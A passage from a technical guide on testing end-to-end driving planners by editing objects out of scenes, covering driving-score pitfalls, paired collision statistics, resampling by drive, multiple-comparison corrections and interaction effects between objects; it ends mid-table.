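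For a claim about safety, the collision rate is the most useful of these measures, because the driving score combines danger with delay. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, one version of the scoring rules also multiplies the score by 0.7 each time the vehicle drives too slowly. Two such penalties multiply it by 0.49, which lowers the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does. If showing a pedestrian to the model prevents a collision but makes the vehicle drive too slowly twice, the driving score barely changes.

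The scoring rules can also differ between papers. Bench2Drive is a set of 220 short CARLA routes, each with one dangerous situation. On these routes, the planner Hydra-NeXt has a driving score of 65.89 under rules that penalize slow driving, but 73.86 under Bench2Drive's standard rules, which report speed separately and allow more time.

Counting every collision can exaggerate the effect of an edit. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that PlanT 2.0 often accelerates after a crash and hits something else, since its training data contained no crashes. A better measure is whether each run had at least one collision, along with the speed of the first impact. AlpaSim, another simulator in LaWanle, similarly freezes its scores at the first collision that is the ego vehicle's fault.

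### Why the driving score can fall with distance

Each infraction multiplies the whole score by a factor below 1, so a vehicle can lose more from infractions than it gains by driving further. Suppose a model hits another vehicle every 2 km on a 10 km route. The table shows its scores if the drive ends at different points.

| Distance driven | Route completion | Infraction score | Driving score | Normalized score |
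|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 20% | 0.60 | 12.0 | 15.5 |
| 4 km | 40% | 0.36 | 14.4 | 31.0 |
| 6 km | 60% | 0.22 | 13.0 | 46.5 |
| 8 km | 80% | 0.13 | 10.4 | 62.0 |
| 10 km | 100% | 0.08 | 7.8 | 77.5 |

The driving score peaks at about 4 km and then falls, although the model drives equally well throughout. This could reverse the result of a scene intervention. If hiding an object makes the vehicle get stuck after 4 km, but the vehicle finishes the route when the object is visible, it scores 14.4 with the object hidden and 7.8 with it visible.

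Zimmerlin and colleagues found the same effect in practice. On long CARLA routes, TransFuser++ completed 68.53% of the distance and had a driving score of 0.96. When they made the vehicle stop early on purpose, it completed only 11.47%, but its score rose to 5.10. They therefore proposed the normalized driving score, which Gerstenecker and colleagues use for PlanT 2.0 on these routes:

normalized driving score = route completion × (infraction score)^(1/d)

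Here d is the distance driven in kilometres. The exponent turns the infraction score into an average penalty per kilometre, so the normalized score rises with distance if the infraction rate stays the same. TransFuser++ had a normalized score of 4.94 for the full drive and 2.27 for the early stop.

The normalized score can also distinguish drivers that complete similar distances. PlanT 2.0 completed 90.6% of the validation routes and its rule-based expert 92.35%, but their normalized scores were 28.6 and 61.55. These scores are not directly comparable with the table above, because Zimmerlin and colleagues multiplied every penalty factor by 0.2 to keep the scores in a familiar range. A collision with a vehicle therefore has a penalty factor of 0.12 instead of 0.6.

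The normalized score is too harsh on short routes. One collision with a vehicle over 150 m multiplies the score by 0.6^(1/0.15), or about 0.03, even without the extra scaling. Gerstenecker and colleagues use the ordinary driving score on their shorter routes. For the short stretch around an edited object, reporting collisions and completion separately is simpler.

### Testing paired collisions

With a yes-or-no outcome, each pair of runs has four possible results. Suppose a tester drives 200 routes twice, once with a pedestrian visible and once with the pedestrian hidden:

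| | Collision when hidden | No collision when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Collision when visible | 10 | 4 |
| No collision when visible | 12 | 174 |

Hiding the pedestrian raised the number of routes with a collision from 14 to 22 out of 200, an increase of 4 percentage points. The outcome was the same in both runs on 184 routes, so the evidence about which version is more dangerous comes from the other 16. Of these, 12 had a collision only when the pedestrian was hidden and 4 only when the pedestrian was visible.

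If hiding the pedestrian made no difference, each of those 16 routes would be equally likely to fall on either side, like 16 tosses of a fair coin. The exact form of McNemar's test calculates how often the split would be at least as uneven as 12 to 4:

p = 2 × (1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820) / 2¹⁶ = 0.077

The numbers in brackets are the ways to get 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 heads in 16 tosses, and the factor of 2 accounts for equally uneven splits in the other direction. A p of 0.077 is weak evidence that hiding the pedestrian causes collisions, and it is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A common approximation to the same test gives 0.046, which is below the threshold, so the tester should choose the test before seeing the results. Treating the runs as 400 unrelated drives gives about 0.16, because it doesn't account for each route appearing twice.

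The four collisions that happened only with the pedestrian visible could come from replayed cars hitting the ego vehicle from behind, from random variation, or from the model swerving into something else. Random variation adds collisions about equally in both conditions, so it does not create a false effect on average, but it makes a real one harder to detect. The tester can measure this variation by running the unedited routes twice with different seeds and counting how often the outcome changes.

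### Rare collisions and near misses

The total number of routes matters less than the number on which the outcome changes. If the outcome changes on five routes, p is 0.063 even when all five change in the same direction, so the test needs at least six such routes to reach 0.05.

If the true rates match the example, the outcome changes on 8% of routes and those changes split 3 to 1. The tester then needs about 30 routes with a changed outcome to have an 80% chance of reaching p = 0.05, which means driving about 375 routes twice each. If collisions are ten times rarer, the tester needs about 3,750 routes. If no collision happens on 200 routes, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%.

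Collision rates also vary considerably between repeated tests. When Renz and colleagues evaluated the first PlanT three times on the same benchmark, it hit other vehicles 0.31 times per kilometre on average, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

Near-miss measures, such as the smallest clearance, the shortest time to collision and the hardest braking required, are informative even when a drive has no collision. If a vehicle passes 1.2 m from a pedestrian who is visible and 0.2 m from the same pedestrian when hidden, the collision count is zero both times, but hiding the pedestrian reduced the clearance by 1 m.

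Measures such as the smallest clearance usually need fewer runs than collisions do. Suppose hiding the pedestrian reduces the smallest clearance by 0.3 m on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.8 m between routes. About 56 routes are then enough for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, compared with 375 for collisions.

A change in clearance matters for safety only if the vehicle comes close to the pedestrian. Passing at 6 m instead of 9 m is hardly more dangerous, so the tester should cap the clearance at a value such as 2 m. Clearance is zero whether the vehicle hits the pedestrian at 1 m/s or at 8 m/s, so the tester needs the impact speed to tell these collisions apart.

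### Whether open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving

Closed-loop tests are slow and noisy, so researchers have long asked whether open-loop (offline) scores could replace them. Klingner (2022), in *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation*, credits Codevilla and colleagues with showing that offline scores correlate poorly with driving quality.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li and colleagues (2024) found that a simple network given only the vehicle's own motion, with no information about the scene, matched the best planners of the time on nuScenes. One reason is that most nuScenes driving is easy to extrapolate. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iPad*, put the share of trivial straight driving at about 75%.

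The iPad paper also compares planning error with closed-loop results on Bench2Drive. A selection of its figures shows how little the error reveals:

| Planner | Planning error | Success rate | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.62 m | 35.0% | 63.5 |
| UniAD-Base | 0.73 m | 16.4% | 45.8 |
| iPad | 0.97 m | 35.9% | 65.0 |
| TCP | 1.70 m | 15.0% | 40.7 |
| TCP-traj | 1.70 m | 30.0% | 59.9 |

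TCP and TCP-traj are versions of one planner that differ in how they turn its output into driving. They have the same planning error, but TCP-traj succeeds twice as often.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) tested the question more systematically by collecting published results. It reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between planning error and driving score across seven planners. A negative correlation would fit the idea that lower error goes with better driving, but with only seven planners, this one is indistinguishable from zero. Recalculating it from the study's printed figures gives −0.14, which is also indistinguishable from zero. The sample is also too small to rule out a strong relation.

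The study found a much closer relation for the NAVSIM score, which measures a plan's collisions, departures from the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. Across eight planners, its rank correlation with the driving score was 0.90. With so few planners, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.5 to nearly 1.

This correlation does not show that NAVSIM predicts safety. Of the NAVSIM score's parts, progress had the highest correlation with the driving score, at 0.83, and collisions the lowest, at 0.45. This is partly because the driving score also rewards progress, and partly because all eight planners avoided collisions in at least 97.8% of NAVSIM scenes, so their collision scores differed little.

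The planner SafeDrive had the best NAVSIM results for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but came fifth in driving score. The study attributes this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because the scores for these eight planners were calculated under Bench2Drive's standard rules, which, according to the study, leave slow driving out of the driving score.

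LaWanle found a larger gap for turning, a basic skill. Four models planned turns successfully in 86% to 95% of NAVSIM cases but completed only 9% to 68% of turns in closed loop, even though the closed-loop success rule was more lenient.

Some results show the opposite. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, ran the model VaVAM in a simulator and measured how far its plans were from the human driver's path. The median distance was 1.2 m in drives that ended in a collision and 2.0 m in drives that finished the route. Drives that end in a collision are often shorter, which gives the vehicle less time to drift away from the human's path, so this difference does not mean that copying the human causes collisions.

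### From planning error to plan shift

Almost all of this evidence concerns planning error or scores for whole plans, so it does not settle whether plan shift predicts an object's effect in closed loop. Planning error and plan shift can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network. The network that received only the vehicle's own motion had a low planning error, but erasing a pedestrian from the scene would not change its plan, so measuring plan shift would show that it ignores pedestrians.

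A few experiments compare changes in plans with changes in driving. Zhang and colleagues smoothed each plan before the vehicle carried it out. They kept the last waypoint fixed, so the final displacement between the original and smoothed plans was zero and could not reveal the change. The smoothing changed the average planning error by only 0.03 m, yet it raised the closed-loop score from 23.1 to 39.6 for VaVAM and from 27.8 to 37.3 for UniAD.

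LaWanle tested whether the direction of a shift matters by rotating each plan to correct the vehicle's heading error in turns that models had failed. The typical correction was 0.7° in one simulator and 1.8° in another, which moves a point 20 m ahead by about 0.2 m and 0.6 m, respectively. With the correction, 36 of 71 failed turns succeeded, compared with only 3 when the rotations were the same size but in random directions. Small shifts can therefore decide the outcome if they are consistently in the right direction.

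The main evidence for plan shift is still its correlation with collisions, which Schreier and colleagues found for whole detectors. To test plan shift for single objects, researchers would have to hide the same objects in open and closed loop and check whether hiding the ones that shift the plan most also causes the most collisions.

### Studies that edit a scene and then drive it

Very few published studies edit an object and then let the tested model drive. Most measure only changes in the model's plan. Yang and colleagues edited recorded frames, which do not change with the model's actions. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez worked in CARLA, which could have continued the drive, but they reported only changes in the planned speed and path. Most of the studies that come closest are less direct tests. Renz and colleagues let a rule-based expert drive, Schreier and colleagues compared whole detectors,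 and *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* tested safety controllers. Cercola and colleagues changed a single object, the car ahead, for a model that drives from camera images, but they used only 24 scenes.

Renz and colleagues come closest to testing whether plan shift identifies the objects that matter in closed loop. In their test, a planner ranks the vehicles around it by importance but does not drive. The rule-based expert then drives while seeing only the top-ranked vehicle. The relative filtered driving score is the expert's driving score in this run divided by its score when it sees every vehicle.

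For PlanCNN, one of the planners, the researchers ranked vehicles by plan shift, which is how far the planned waypoints moved when they removed each vehicle from the input in turn. The expert kept 83% of its normal score when it was given only the vehicle with the largest shift, compared with 29% when it was given only the nearest vehicle. This is good evidence that plan shift can identify vehicles that matter for driving. Ranking by PlanT's attention weights gave a higher figure, 97%, but PlanT is a different planner, so the result does not show that attention is the better measure.

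The filtered score has two limitations as a measure of reliance. First, the expert avoids collisions by reacting to one vehicle at a time, so it drives almost as well when it sees only the right one. A driver that has to watch several vehicles at once might do much worse. Second, the planner never drives, so the score shows whether the planner ranks the right vehicle first, but not whether it would brake for that vehicle.

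Other studies edit scenes to cause collisions. *CounterScene* (2026) starts from a recorded drive without a collision, picks the road user whose behavior kept it safe, and removes that road user's safety margin. In one example, a car that had followed the ego vehicle at a safe distance now drives into it from behind. Such scenes are useful for finding dangerous situations, but such a collision depends mostly on the other driver. To measure the model's reliance on the following car, a tester would have to run the dangerous scene twice, once with the car visible to the model and once with it hidden.

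## Combining effects over many scenes

Testers who measure an object's effect in hundreds of scenes usually report the average, which can hide whether the model reacts where it should. The precision of that average depends more on the number of separate drives the scenes come from than on the number of scenes.

### Which scenes the average covers

A tester can average the effect over every frame in a dataset, only the frames that contain the object, or only the frames that require a reaction. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 frames. A pedestrian appears in 100 of them, and 20 of those require a reaction. Removing the pedestrian shifts planner A's plan by 0.1 m in those 20 frames and by 0.3 m in the other 80. For planner B, the shifts are 1.0 m and 0.02 m.

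| Scenes in the average | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 frames | 0.026 m | 0.022 m |
| 100 with a pedestrian | 0.26 m | 0.22 m |
| 20 that call for a reaction | 0.10 m | 1.00 m |

Planner A scores higher than planner B in the first two rows, although planner B is the one that reacts when a pedestrian is in the way. The average over all frames also depends on how common pedestrians are. The other 900 frames have no pedestrian to remove and count as zero, so the same planner would score twice as high in a city with twice as many pedestrians.

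Most recorded driving calls for no reaction. *Data Limitations for Modeling Top-Down Effects on Drivers' Attention* (2024) examined three datasets and found that drivers were keeping their speed, standing still or speeding up in 81% of frames in one, 78% in another and 46% in the third. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, measured how such scenes affect driving scores. A program that held its speed and heading scored 79% on unfiltered data, while human drivers scored 91%. After the researchers removed scenes that this program handled well and scenes that were badly annotated, the program scored 22% and the humans 95%.

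The choice of scenes can also change how real models rank. Yang and colleagues calculated a NAVSIM score for their six models over 783 Singapore scenes, and again over the 246 of those scenes with a pedestrian near the vehicle's path. AutoVLA fell from first place to fifth, and DiffusionDriveV2 fell from third to sixth. The two rankings were practically unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.09.

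Even on the same set of scenes, an average can rise because a model responds more often or because it responds more strongly. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, separated the two for the planner NoRD, whose average progress score rose by 0.091 after further training. Its plans passed the required checks in 92.3% of scenes, up from 81.7%, while progress within the passed scenes rose only from 0.846 to 0.847. A tester can split the effect of an object in the same way, into the share of scenes with a response and the size of the response in those scenes.

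### Mean, median and upper percentiles

Suppose removing a pedestrian shifts one planner's plan by 0.02 m in 950 scenes and by 3 m in 50. The mean shift is (950 × 0.02 + 50 × 3) / 1,000 = 0.169 m. A second planner's plan shifts by 0.17 m in every scene, so its mean is nearly the same.

| Summary | Rare large shifts | Constant small shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.169 m | 0.17 m |
| Median | 0.02 m | 0.17 m |
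| 90th percentile | 0.02 m | 0.17 m |
| 99th percentile | 3 m | 0.17 m |
| Share of scenes above 0.5 m | 5% | 0% |
| Share of scenes above 0.1 m | 5% | 100% |

The mean doesn't distinguish these planners, and judged by the median, the first one appears to ignore pedestrians. The 99th percentile reflects the large shifts but would be the same if they occurred in only 2% of scenes. The share of scenes with shifts above a threshold measures how often large shifts occur, but it depends heavily on the threshold, so the tester should set that before seeing the results. None of these figures shows whether the 50 large shifts occurred in the scenes that called for a reaction. The first planner may be driving well if they did, but it is erratic if they didn't.

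Long tails like this occur in practice. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted irrelevant road users, the forecast error changed by 0.1 m or less in most scenes, but by up to 8 m in a few.

When the effects have a long tail, a significance test can also seem to contradict the mean. Zhu and colleagues measured how far the simulated vehicle strayed from NoRD's plan, before and after training. The mean distance changed by 0.003 m, with an interval that included zero. Yet the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size instead of averaging them, gave a p-value below 0.0001. Both results can be right if most scenes changed slightly in one direction and a few changed a lot in the other.

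### Signed and unsigned effects

A signed effect, such as a change in speed or clearance, can average to zero even when the model responds in every scene. If seeing a pedestrian makes a planner drive 1 m/s slower in half the scenes and 1 m/s faster in the other half, the mean change is zero. Counting the two directions separately avoids this. Yang and colleagues did so for collisions. For SimLingo, having the pedestrian in view turned a collision into a safe pass 21 times and a safe pass into a collision 30 times. This was a net increase of only nine collisions, but the outcome changed in 51 cases.

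An unsigned effect, such as the plan shift, has the opposite problem, because noise keeps it above zero even when the edit has no effect. In the earlier example, random sampling alone shifts a waypoint by 0.89 m on average. Over 1,000 independent scenes, the 95% interval for an edit with no effect would run from about 0.86 to 0.92 m. Adding scenes narrows this interval but doesn't move it toward zero. The average shift therefore has to be compared with the average for control edits in the same scenes, not with zero.

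### Frames from the same drive

Consecutive frames show nearly the same road, the same pedestrian and the same speed, so a second frame adds less information than a second drive. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, which *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience* (2020) credits to Kish:

effective number of frames = number of frames / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

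Here m is the number of frames per drive, and r is the correlation between the effects in two frames of the same drive. With 20 frames from each of 50 drives and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 1,000 frames carry as much information as about 95 independent ones. Taking more frames from the same drives would hardly help, because at this correlation a drive never carries more information than two independent frames.

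Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found losses of this kind in language model tests where several questions share one passage of text. Accounting for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error on one test and raised it by 10% on another. The loss is larger still for measurements taken in quick succession. *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (2026), on estimating a vehicle's position from its own sensors, gives an example of 1,000 scans in which consecutive errors have a correlation of 0.99. The correct interval is thirteen times as wide as the one that treats the scans as independent.

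The usual remedy is to resample whole drives, a form of the method called bootstrapping:

1. Group the data by drive, keeping together all frames, edits, seeds and models that belong to one drive.
2. Draw as many drives as the dataset has, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Calculate the average effect over all frames in the drawn drives.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the averages is the 95% interval.

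To compare two models, the tester calculates the difference between their results in each draw, so that both are tested on the same drives. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* follows this procedure for 6,019 nuScenes frames, which come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each.

The resampled groups should be the largest units that are still independent of one another, as *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) advises for grouped data in general. The collision-risk study has 28,025 samples from 2,439 simulated runs, but all the runs start from 14 scenes, so the study resamples the scenes. Zhu and colleagues resampled the same results by scene and by whole recording. For one planner's change in driving on the correct side of the road, the interval was about three times as wide when they resampled recordings as when they resampled scenes. For another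 planner, the same change was distinguishable from zero when they resampled scenes but not when they resampled recordings.

Only 1.9% of the 787 cases that called for a reaction showed avoidance. These cases come from at most 246 scenes, so an interval that treats them as independent would be too narrow.

Resampling tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are few groups. *Language2Drive* (2026), a test of whether models follow instructions, bases its NAVSIM intervals on only 19 original recordings. Resampling also can't produce an event that never occurred in the data. Three of the 23 models in *PlanContext* (2026), a benchmark of driving decisions, score exactly zero, so every resample also scores zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. Yet if a model avoids no pedestrian in 50 independent drives, its true avoidance rate could still be about 6%.

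Extra random seeds are a poor substitute for extra drives. For scenes from separate drives, Miller's analysis gives

variance of the average = (variance between scenes + variance between seeds / K) / number of scenes

where K is the number of seeds per scene. If the effect has a standard deviation of 0.8 m between scenes and 0.5 m between seeds, going from one seed to four lowers the variance by 21%. Spending the same computing time on four times as many scenes lowers it by 75%.

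### Rare classes and large objects

Averages for each class of object are often based on very different numbers of examples. Panda and colleagues removed 1,566 cars, 604 people and 531 traffic lights, but only 47 buses and 17 fire hydrants. Fire hydrants had the second-largest average shift, at 0.540 m, ahead of trucks, traffic lights and people. Without the hydrant that had the largest shift, 2.04 m, the average falls to 0.446 m and the class drops from second place to fifth. The researchers describe patterns across classes as reliable, which may hold for the common classes but not for fire hydrants, whose rank depends heavily on one object.

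An average over objects also gives crowded scenes more weight. A frame with 32 objects counts more than five times as much as one with six. Averaging within each frame first and then over frames weights every frame equally, though it measures a slightly different quantity.

Object size also complicates the comparison. In Panda and colleagues' data, the area an object covers in the image had a rank correlation of 0.22 with the plan shift. Buses had the largest shift in their scene in 19.1% of their appearances and cars in 5.0%, but removing a bus usually changes more of the image than removing a car. Size is a less likely explanation for traffic lights, which are small but still shifted the plan more than cars did on average. Comparing only objects that cover equal areas would overcorrect, because an object looks large partly because it is close, and closeness is a good reason to react to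 it. It is better to compare classes at equal distances, and to compare each removal with a control edit of equal area.

Comparisons between edits also need to account for the number of objects deleted. Roelofs and colleagues found that, averaged over all their models, deleting the relevant road users changed the forecast error by 0.145 m and deleting the irrelevant ones changed it by 0.131 m. These effects are similar, but the second edit removed far more road users, because only 13% were relevant. When the researchers deleted as many irrelevant road users as relevant ones, the error changed by only 0.051 m.

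### Many comparisons at once

Testing every object class, model and outcome separately produces false findings. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 64%. If none of the 3,062 removals by Panda and colleagues had a real effect, about 153 would still pass that threshold by chance.

Holm's method limits the chance of even one false finding. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. Both sort the p-values from smallest to largest and give each its own threshold. For five hypothetical object classes:

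| Class | p | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Car | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Truck | 0.021 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Traffic light | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Bicycle | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Holm's method works down the list and stops at the first p above its threshold, so it accepts pedestrians and cars. Benjamini-Hochberg finds the last p at or below its threshold and accepts everything up to and including that row, which adds trucks. Without a correction, traffic lights would be accepted too.

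The correction has to cover every comparison the tester ran, including those left out of the final tables. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this by design. Zhu and colleagues did it by hand, correcting over 38 quantities in one analysis. One planner's fall in driving-direction compliance had a corrected p of 0.134, even though its interval, −0.016 to −0.002, excluded zero.

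### Scenes lost to failed edits

Discarding failed edits can bias the average, because edits don't fail at random. A car close ahead is harder to remove cleanly because it covers much of the image and casts shadows and reflections, and it is also more likely to affect driving behavior.

A study can lose many of its scenes. Manalu and colleagues started from 349 recorded events and ended with fewer than half as many edited objects for each model. They left out events where the model's reasoning named no single removable object or where the edit failed. The remaining scenes differ between models, so a comparison should use only the scenes that all models share, or at least check whether those scenes give the same result.

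A tester can also calculate how much the missing scenes could change the result. Suppose 200 scenes call for a reaction, the edit fails in 60, and the model avoids the pedestrian in 28 of the other 140. The reported avoidance rate is 20%. The rate over all 200 scenes would be 14% if the model avoided the pedestrian in none of the 60 missing scenes, and 44% if it did so in all of them.

A simpler check is to report the result both with and without the doubtful edits. Yang and colleagues' lighting ratios ranged from 0.23 to 0.47 over all nuScenes edits, and from 0.30 to 0.64 over the edits that the separate detection program had verified. Including the failed edits had made the models look less responsive, but every ratio was below 1 either way.

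### How many frames a conclusion takes

Yang and colleagues estimated how many frames each of their measures needs. They took the 170 nuScenes frames that all six models share, drew 400 random subsets of each size, and fitted this formula to the spread of the results:

standard deviation = a × √(1/n − 1/170)

n is the size of the subset, and a describes how much a measure varies from frame to frame. The spread falls to zero at n = 170 because every subset is then the whole pool.

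| Conclusion | Frames needed |
|---|---|
| Relighting moves the plan more than removing the pedestrian does | At most 14, for all six models |
| The model plans a different distance from the human (exposure) | At most 51 for four models, hundreds to thousands for the other two |
| Seeing the pedestrian changes safety (hazard sensitivity) | 57 to 1,326 for five models, no usable figure for SimLingo |

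The number of frames needed grows with the square of a measure's variability and shrinks with the square of its distance from the threshold. DiffusionDrive's exposure of 0.50 differs from the human value of 1 by 0.50, and AutoVLA's 1.01 differs by only 0.01, so with equal variability AutoVLA would need 2,500 times as many frames. AutoVLA's high frame count therefore means only that it plans about as far as a human does.

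Hazard sensitivity takes many scenes to measure for another reason. Only scenes that call for a reaction count towards it, and these made up 11% to 30% of each model's cases in the NAVSIM tests. The formula also fitted this measure poorly, and for four models the estimate exceeds the 170 frames available, so the figure of 1,326 frames is a rough guide. At the paper's conversion of five seconds per frame, that is nearly two hours of driving near pedestrians.

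All these figures are probably too low for a tester who collects frames from a few drives, because Yang and colleagues sampled individual frames rather than whole drives. Fourteen frames drawn at random from the pool cover more situations than fourteen frames from one street. With four frames per drive and a correlation of 0.5 between frames from the same drive, the 51 frames needed for exposure would become about 128. Conclusions about how far a model plans and how steady its plans are need relatively few frames, while the conclusion about safety-relevant reliance needs the most.

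### From Boston to Singapore

An average from one city may not hold in another. Yang and colleagues tested this by writing down seven predictions based on 88 frames from Boston before they calculated anything from 148 frames from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. The test covers five models, because the sixth, Alpamayo 1.5, came out after they had written the predictions.

| Prediction for Singapore | Held? | Result |
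|---|---|---|
| Relighting moves every model's plan more than removing the pedestrian | Yes | Upper limit of the ratio at most 0.70 |
| Hazard sensitivity stays below 0.15, including its interval | No | Upper limits of 0.18 and 0.20 for two models |
| Models keep their order in exposure | Yes | Rank correlation 0.90 |
| Models keep their order in specificity (steadiness when no reaction is needed) | Yes | Rank correlation 0.60 |
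| More than 70% of values stay within their Boston intervals | No | 60% did |
| Models whose plans move in more different directions under the two edits change less between cities | No | Rank correlation −0.90, the opposite |
| SimLingo collides most, whether or not the pedestrian is visible | Yes | Rates within 2.7 points of each other |

Four of the seven held, and the models' rankings transferred better than the values. Rankings are easier to predict when the models differ widely, and SimLingo's exposure is more than four times DiffusionDrive's. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model usually needs the value, since even the best of five models may not stop for pedestrians.

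The failure on hazard sensitivity was mostly due to imprecise estimates. The two models' estimates were 0.09 and 0.11, both below the limit, but 148 frames were too few to rule out values above it. The prediction for specificity held, but it could have done so by chance. Its correlation only just reached the required 0.6, and a random order of five models does so 17.5% of the time. The prediction also required SimLingo to come last, and a random order meets both conditions 9% of the time.

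### Rank correlations over six models

Yang and colleagues also asked which measure best predicts how often each of the six models keeps clear of pedestrians in NAVSIM's Singapore scenes. Specificity in Boston had a rank correlation of 0.83 with that outcome, compared with 0.43 for planning error and 0.09 for the NAVSIM leaderboard. They treat this comparison as exploratory, which is justified with only six models.

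With six models, a rank correlation has to reach 0.89 to be significant at the 0.05 level, and 0.83 gives a p-value of 0.058. Specificity also had the strongest correlation of five measures, and five unrelated measures would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one correlation this strong, in either direction. The low correlations are inconclusive too. A measured value of 0.43 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.6 to 0.9, so it doesn't show that planning error fails to predict behavior near pedestrians.

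A single model can also change the result substantially. If two rankings of six models are identical except that one model moves from first place to last, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.14. The six models are not fully independent, since LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 belong to one family and were trained on the same kind of data. Resampling drives only measures the uncertainty from the choice of scenes, so measuring the uncertainty from the choice of models would require more models.

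### What to report with an average

A reader can judge an average effect if the report gives the details below. The hypothetical example concerns the clearance gained when a model can see a pedestrian.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Scenes | 1,200 frames from 60 drives; 400 contain a pedestrian; 90, from 35 drives, call for a reaction |
| Exclusions | 12 of the 90 dropped because the pedestrian was still visible after the edit; rule set in advance |
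| Average effect | Clearance gain of 0.3 m; 95% interval 0.1 to 0.5 m, from resampling drives |
| Distribution | Median 0.05 m; 90th percentile 1.2 m; gain of at least 0.5 m in 14 scenes, loss of at least 0.5 m in 3 |
| Control edits | Average change of 0.02 m when the editor refilled equally large patches of empty road |
| Comparisons | One planned in advance; eight by object class, with Holm's correction and the number of objects in each class |

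## When objects hide or strengthen one another's effects

Removing one object at a time shows the effect that object has when all the others are still in the scene. If another object would have had the same effect, the removal doesn't change the planner's behavior, even when the planner responds to both.

### Two cars at a T-junction

Lusvarghi and colleagues describe an ego vehicle that wants to turn left at a T-junction and waits for two approaching cars. If a tester removes either car, the vehicle still waits for the other, so each car seems irrelevant. But a vehicle that ignored both would pull out in front of them.

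The usual method has long been to remove objects one at a time. *Who Make Drivers Stop?* (2020) looks for the object that made a driver stop. It masks each object in turn in every video frame and selects the one whose absence makes a driving model most confident about going. The method always selects exactly one object. At the T-junction, removing either car alone would not raise the model's confidence much, so small unrelated differences would decide which car the method selects.

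Lusvarghi and colleagues start from an empty road instead. The planner makes a reference plan with no other road users, then a plan with only one, and the average displacement between the two plans is that road user's relevance. At the T-junction, the vehicle turns if the road is empty and waits if either car is there, so both cars count as relevant.

The two methods measure different effects. If v is the outcome with a given set of objects in the scene:

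leave-one-out effect = v(all objects) − v(all except this one)

add-one-in effect = v(this object alone) − v(no objects)

The researchers applied the second method to Autoware in 10,000 simulated scenarios at a T-junction with one lane in each direction and no traffic lights. Autoware received each car's true position, speed and path over the next ten seconds, and planned five seconds ahead. Single cars shifted Autoware's plan by 0 to 10.4 m on average.

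They then trained a small model to estimate a car's relevance from its movement and the ego vehicle's. The estimates had a typical error of 0.5 m and took 0.9 milliseconds per car, while Autoware took about 160 milliseconds to make a new plan. In maps drawn from these estimates, the relevant cars were ahead of the ego vehicle or in lanes that crossed its path, and never behind it. Raising the ego vehicle's speed from 20 to 50 km/h made the effects larger but did not change where the relevant cars were.

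The paper does not compare the two methods over the 10,000 scenarios, so it is unclear how many relevant cars removal would have missed. The other traffic also still influences the empty-road test, because each car follows the path it took in the full simulation. For example, a car that slowed down behind another one still slows down when it is alone.

### The interaction effect

Suppose the planner in the T-junction example plans 20 m of progress on an empty road, and 0 m if either or both cars are there. The interaction effect is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not add up to:

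interaction effect = v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(none) = 0 − 0 − 0 + 20 = 20 m

Each car alone reduces progress by 20 m, so both together would reduce it by 40 m if their effects were independent. With both present, the reduction is still 20 m, because a vehicle that is already waiting cannot make less progress. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the same formula for two treatments, where the outcome is the share of patients who respond.

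With two objects, the interaction effect also equals either object's leave-one-out effect minus its add-one-in effect, which here is 0 − (−20) = 20 m. A tester who has measured both effects for one object therefore needs no further runs to calculate the interaction.

The problem is better described as an interaction than as confounding, the term Lusvarghi and colleagues use. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* defines an interaction as a joint effect that differs from the sum of the individual effects. Lusvarghi and colleagues define a confounder as something that creates a spurious association, but the tester decides which cars are in the scene, so there is no spurious association to remove. Removing the first car really does make no difference while the second is there. The leave-one-out effect correctly measures this, and the add-one-in effect correctly measures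 the difference the first car makes when the second is absent.

### Objects that matter only together

Adding objects one at a time fails in the opposite case, when objects have an effect only together. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez show a scene in which two slow cars block both lanes ahead and force the ego vehicle to slow down. Suppose the ego vehicle plans 60 m of progress on an empty road. It still plans 60 m with one slow car, because it can use the free lane, but only 40 m with both. Removing either car therefore increases progress by 20 m, while adding either one to the empty road changes nothing, so only removal detects their effects.

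The table compares these two cases with two others. Progress and effects are in metres, and each pair of effects lists the first object's effect, then the second's.

| Scene | None | First only | Second only | Both | Leave-one-out effects | Add-one-in effects | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either car blocks the turn | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | −20, −20 | +20 |
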